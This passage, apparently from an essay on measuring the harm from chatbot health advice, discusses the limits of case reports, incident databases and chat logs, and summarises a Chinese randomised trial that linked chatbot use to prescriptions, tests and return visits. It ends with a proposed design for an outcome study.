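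Good advice can fail for reasons that no grader, lay or expert, could predict from the answer. *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, an analysis of Reddit posts, includes a user whom ChatGPT told to go to the emergency room. The user was reluctant because a visit might complicate a workers' compensation claim.

### From cases to rates

A case report can prove that a route to harm exists, but it can't show how often people are harmed that way. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users came to serious harm each week, there would be about 12,000 injuries a year. At one in a billion, there would be about 12. A handful of published cases is compatible with either rate. Journals also prefer surprising cases, so they are much more likely to publish a case about a man who ate bromide than one about a man who stayed hoarse for too long. The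 heart attack was likewise more likely to be written up than an ordinary trip to the doctor.

Incident counts have these problems too, and the number of reports is not the number of injuries. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that reproduces the bromide report, files several reports under that one incident. Doctors also can't report a link to AI use if they don't know the patient used it. In the Saudi survey, 66.3% of the 383 people who answered the question had not told their clinician about using AI. Some of the Reddit users hid it because they expected to be dismissed. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that drug makers must monitor medicines after approval, but there is no comparable system for health advice from language models.

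Logs do provide a denominator, the total number of conversations, but most don't record what happened afterward. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* is a partial exception. It covers 116,890 sessions in 2025 on Symptomate, a public symptom checker, and includes the urgency level the tool assigned to each problem and what users said they intended to do next, but not what they did.

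The best existing example of how to collect outcome data is a randomised trial at a large public hospital in China. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave some patients access to a chatbot before their outpatient appointments and linked the chat logs to hospital records for more than 10,000 visits. Access reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. The chatbot nearly always attached cautions to antibiotics and traditional medicines but recommended tests freely. Graders would probably have approved of each caution individually, but they could not have seen the overall shift in care.

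Patients with access were no worse off in the short term, and were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, though this could be due to chance. They also said they were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the changes were good overall, since some of the missing prescriptions may have been needed.

| Record | Size | What it records after the answer |
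|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Over 500,000 conversations | Nothing |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 15,555 conversations | Users' later chats, but no health outcomes |
| Symptomate sessions | 116,890 sessions | What users said they would do |
| Saudi survey | 383 answers on telling a clinician | What people remembered doing |
| Chen and colleagues | Over 10,000 visits | Prescriptions, tests and return visits |

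The Chinese trial can't show whether chatbots keep people from seeking care, because everyone in it had already booked an appointment. It was also too small to detect rare injuries. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, probably fewer than about 1,000 people. To show with 95% confidence that serious harm affects fewer than one user in 10,000, researchers would have to follow about 30,000 users and find no cases.

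A study of people diagnosing themselves would need each person's whole conversation with the chatbot, the date they sought care, and any later diagnosis, hospital admission or death. It would have to follow those who never went to a doctor, and compare users with similar people who had no chatbot. Researchers could start with donated chat histories if donors also agreed to share their medical records. Clinicians would then have to grade the chatbot's answers without knowing what had happened to the users, so that researchers could count how many of the people who came to harm had received a well-graded answer.
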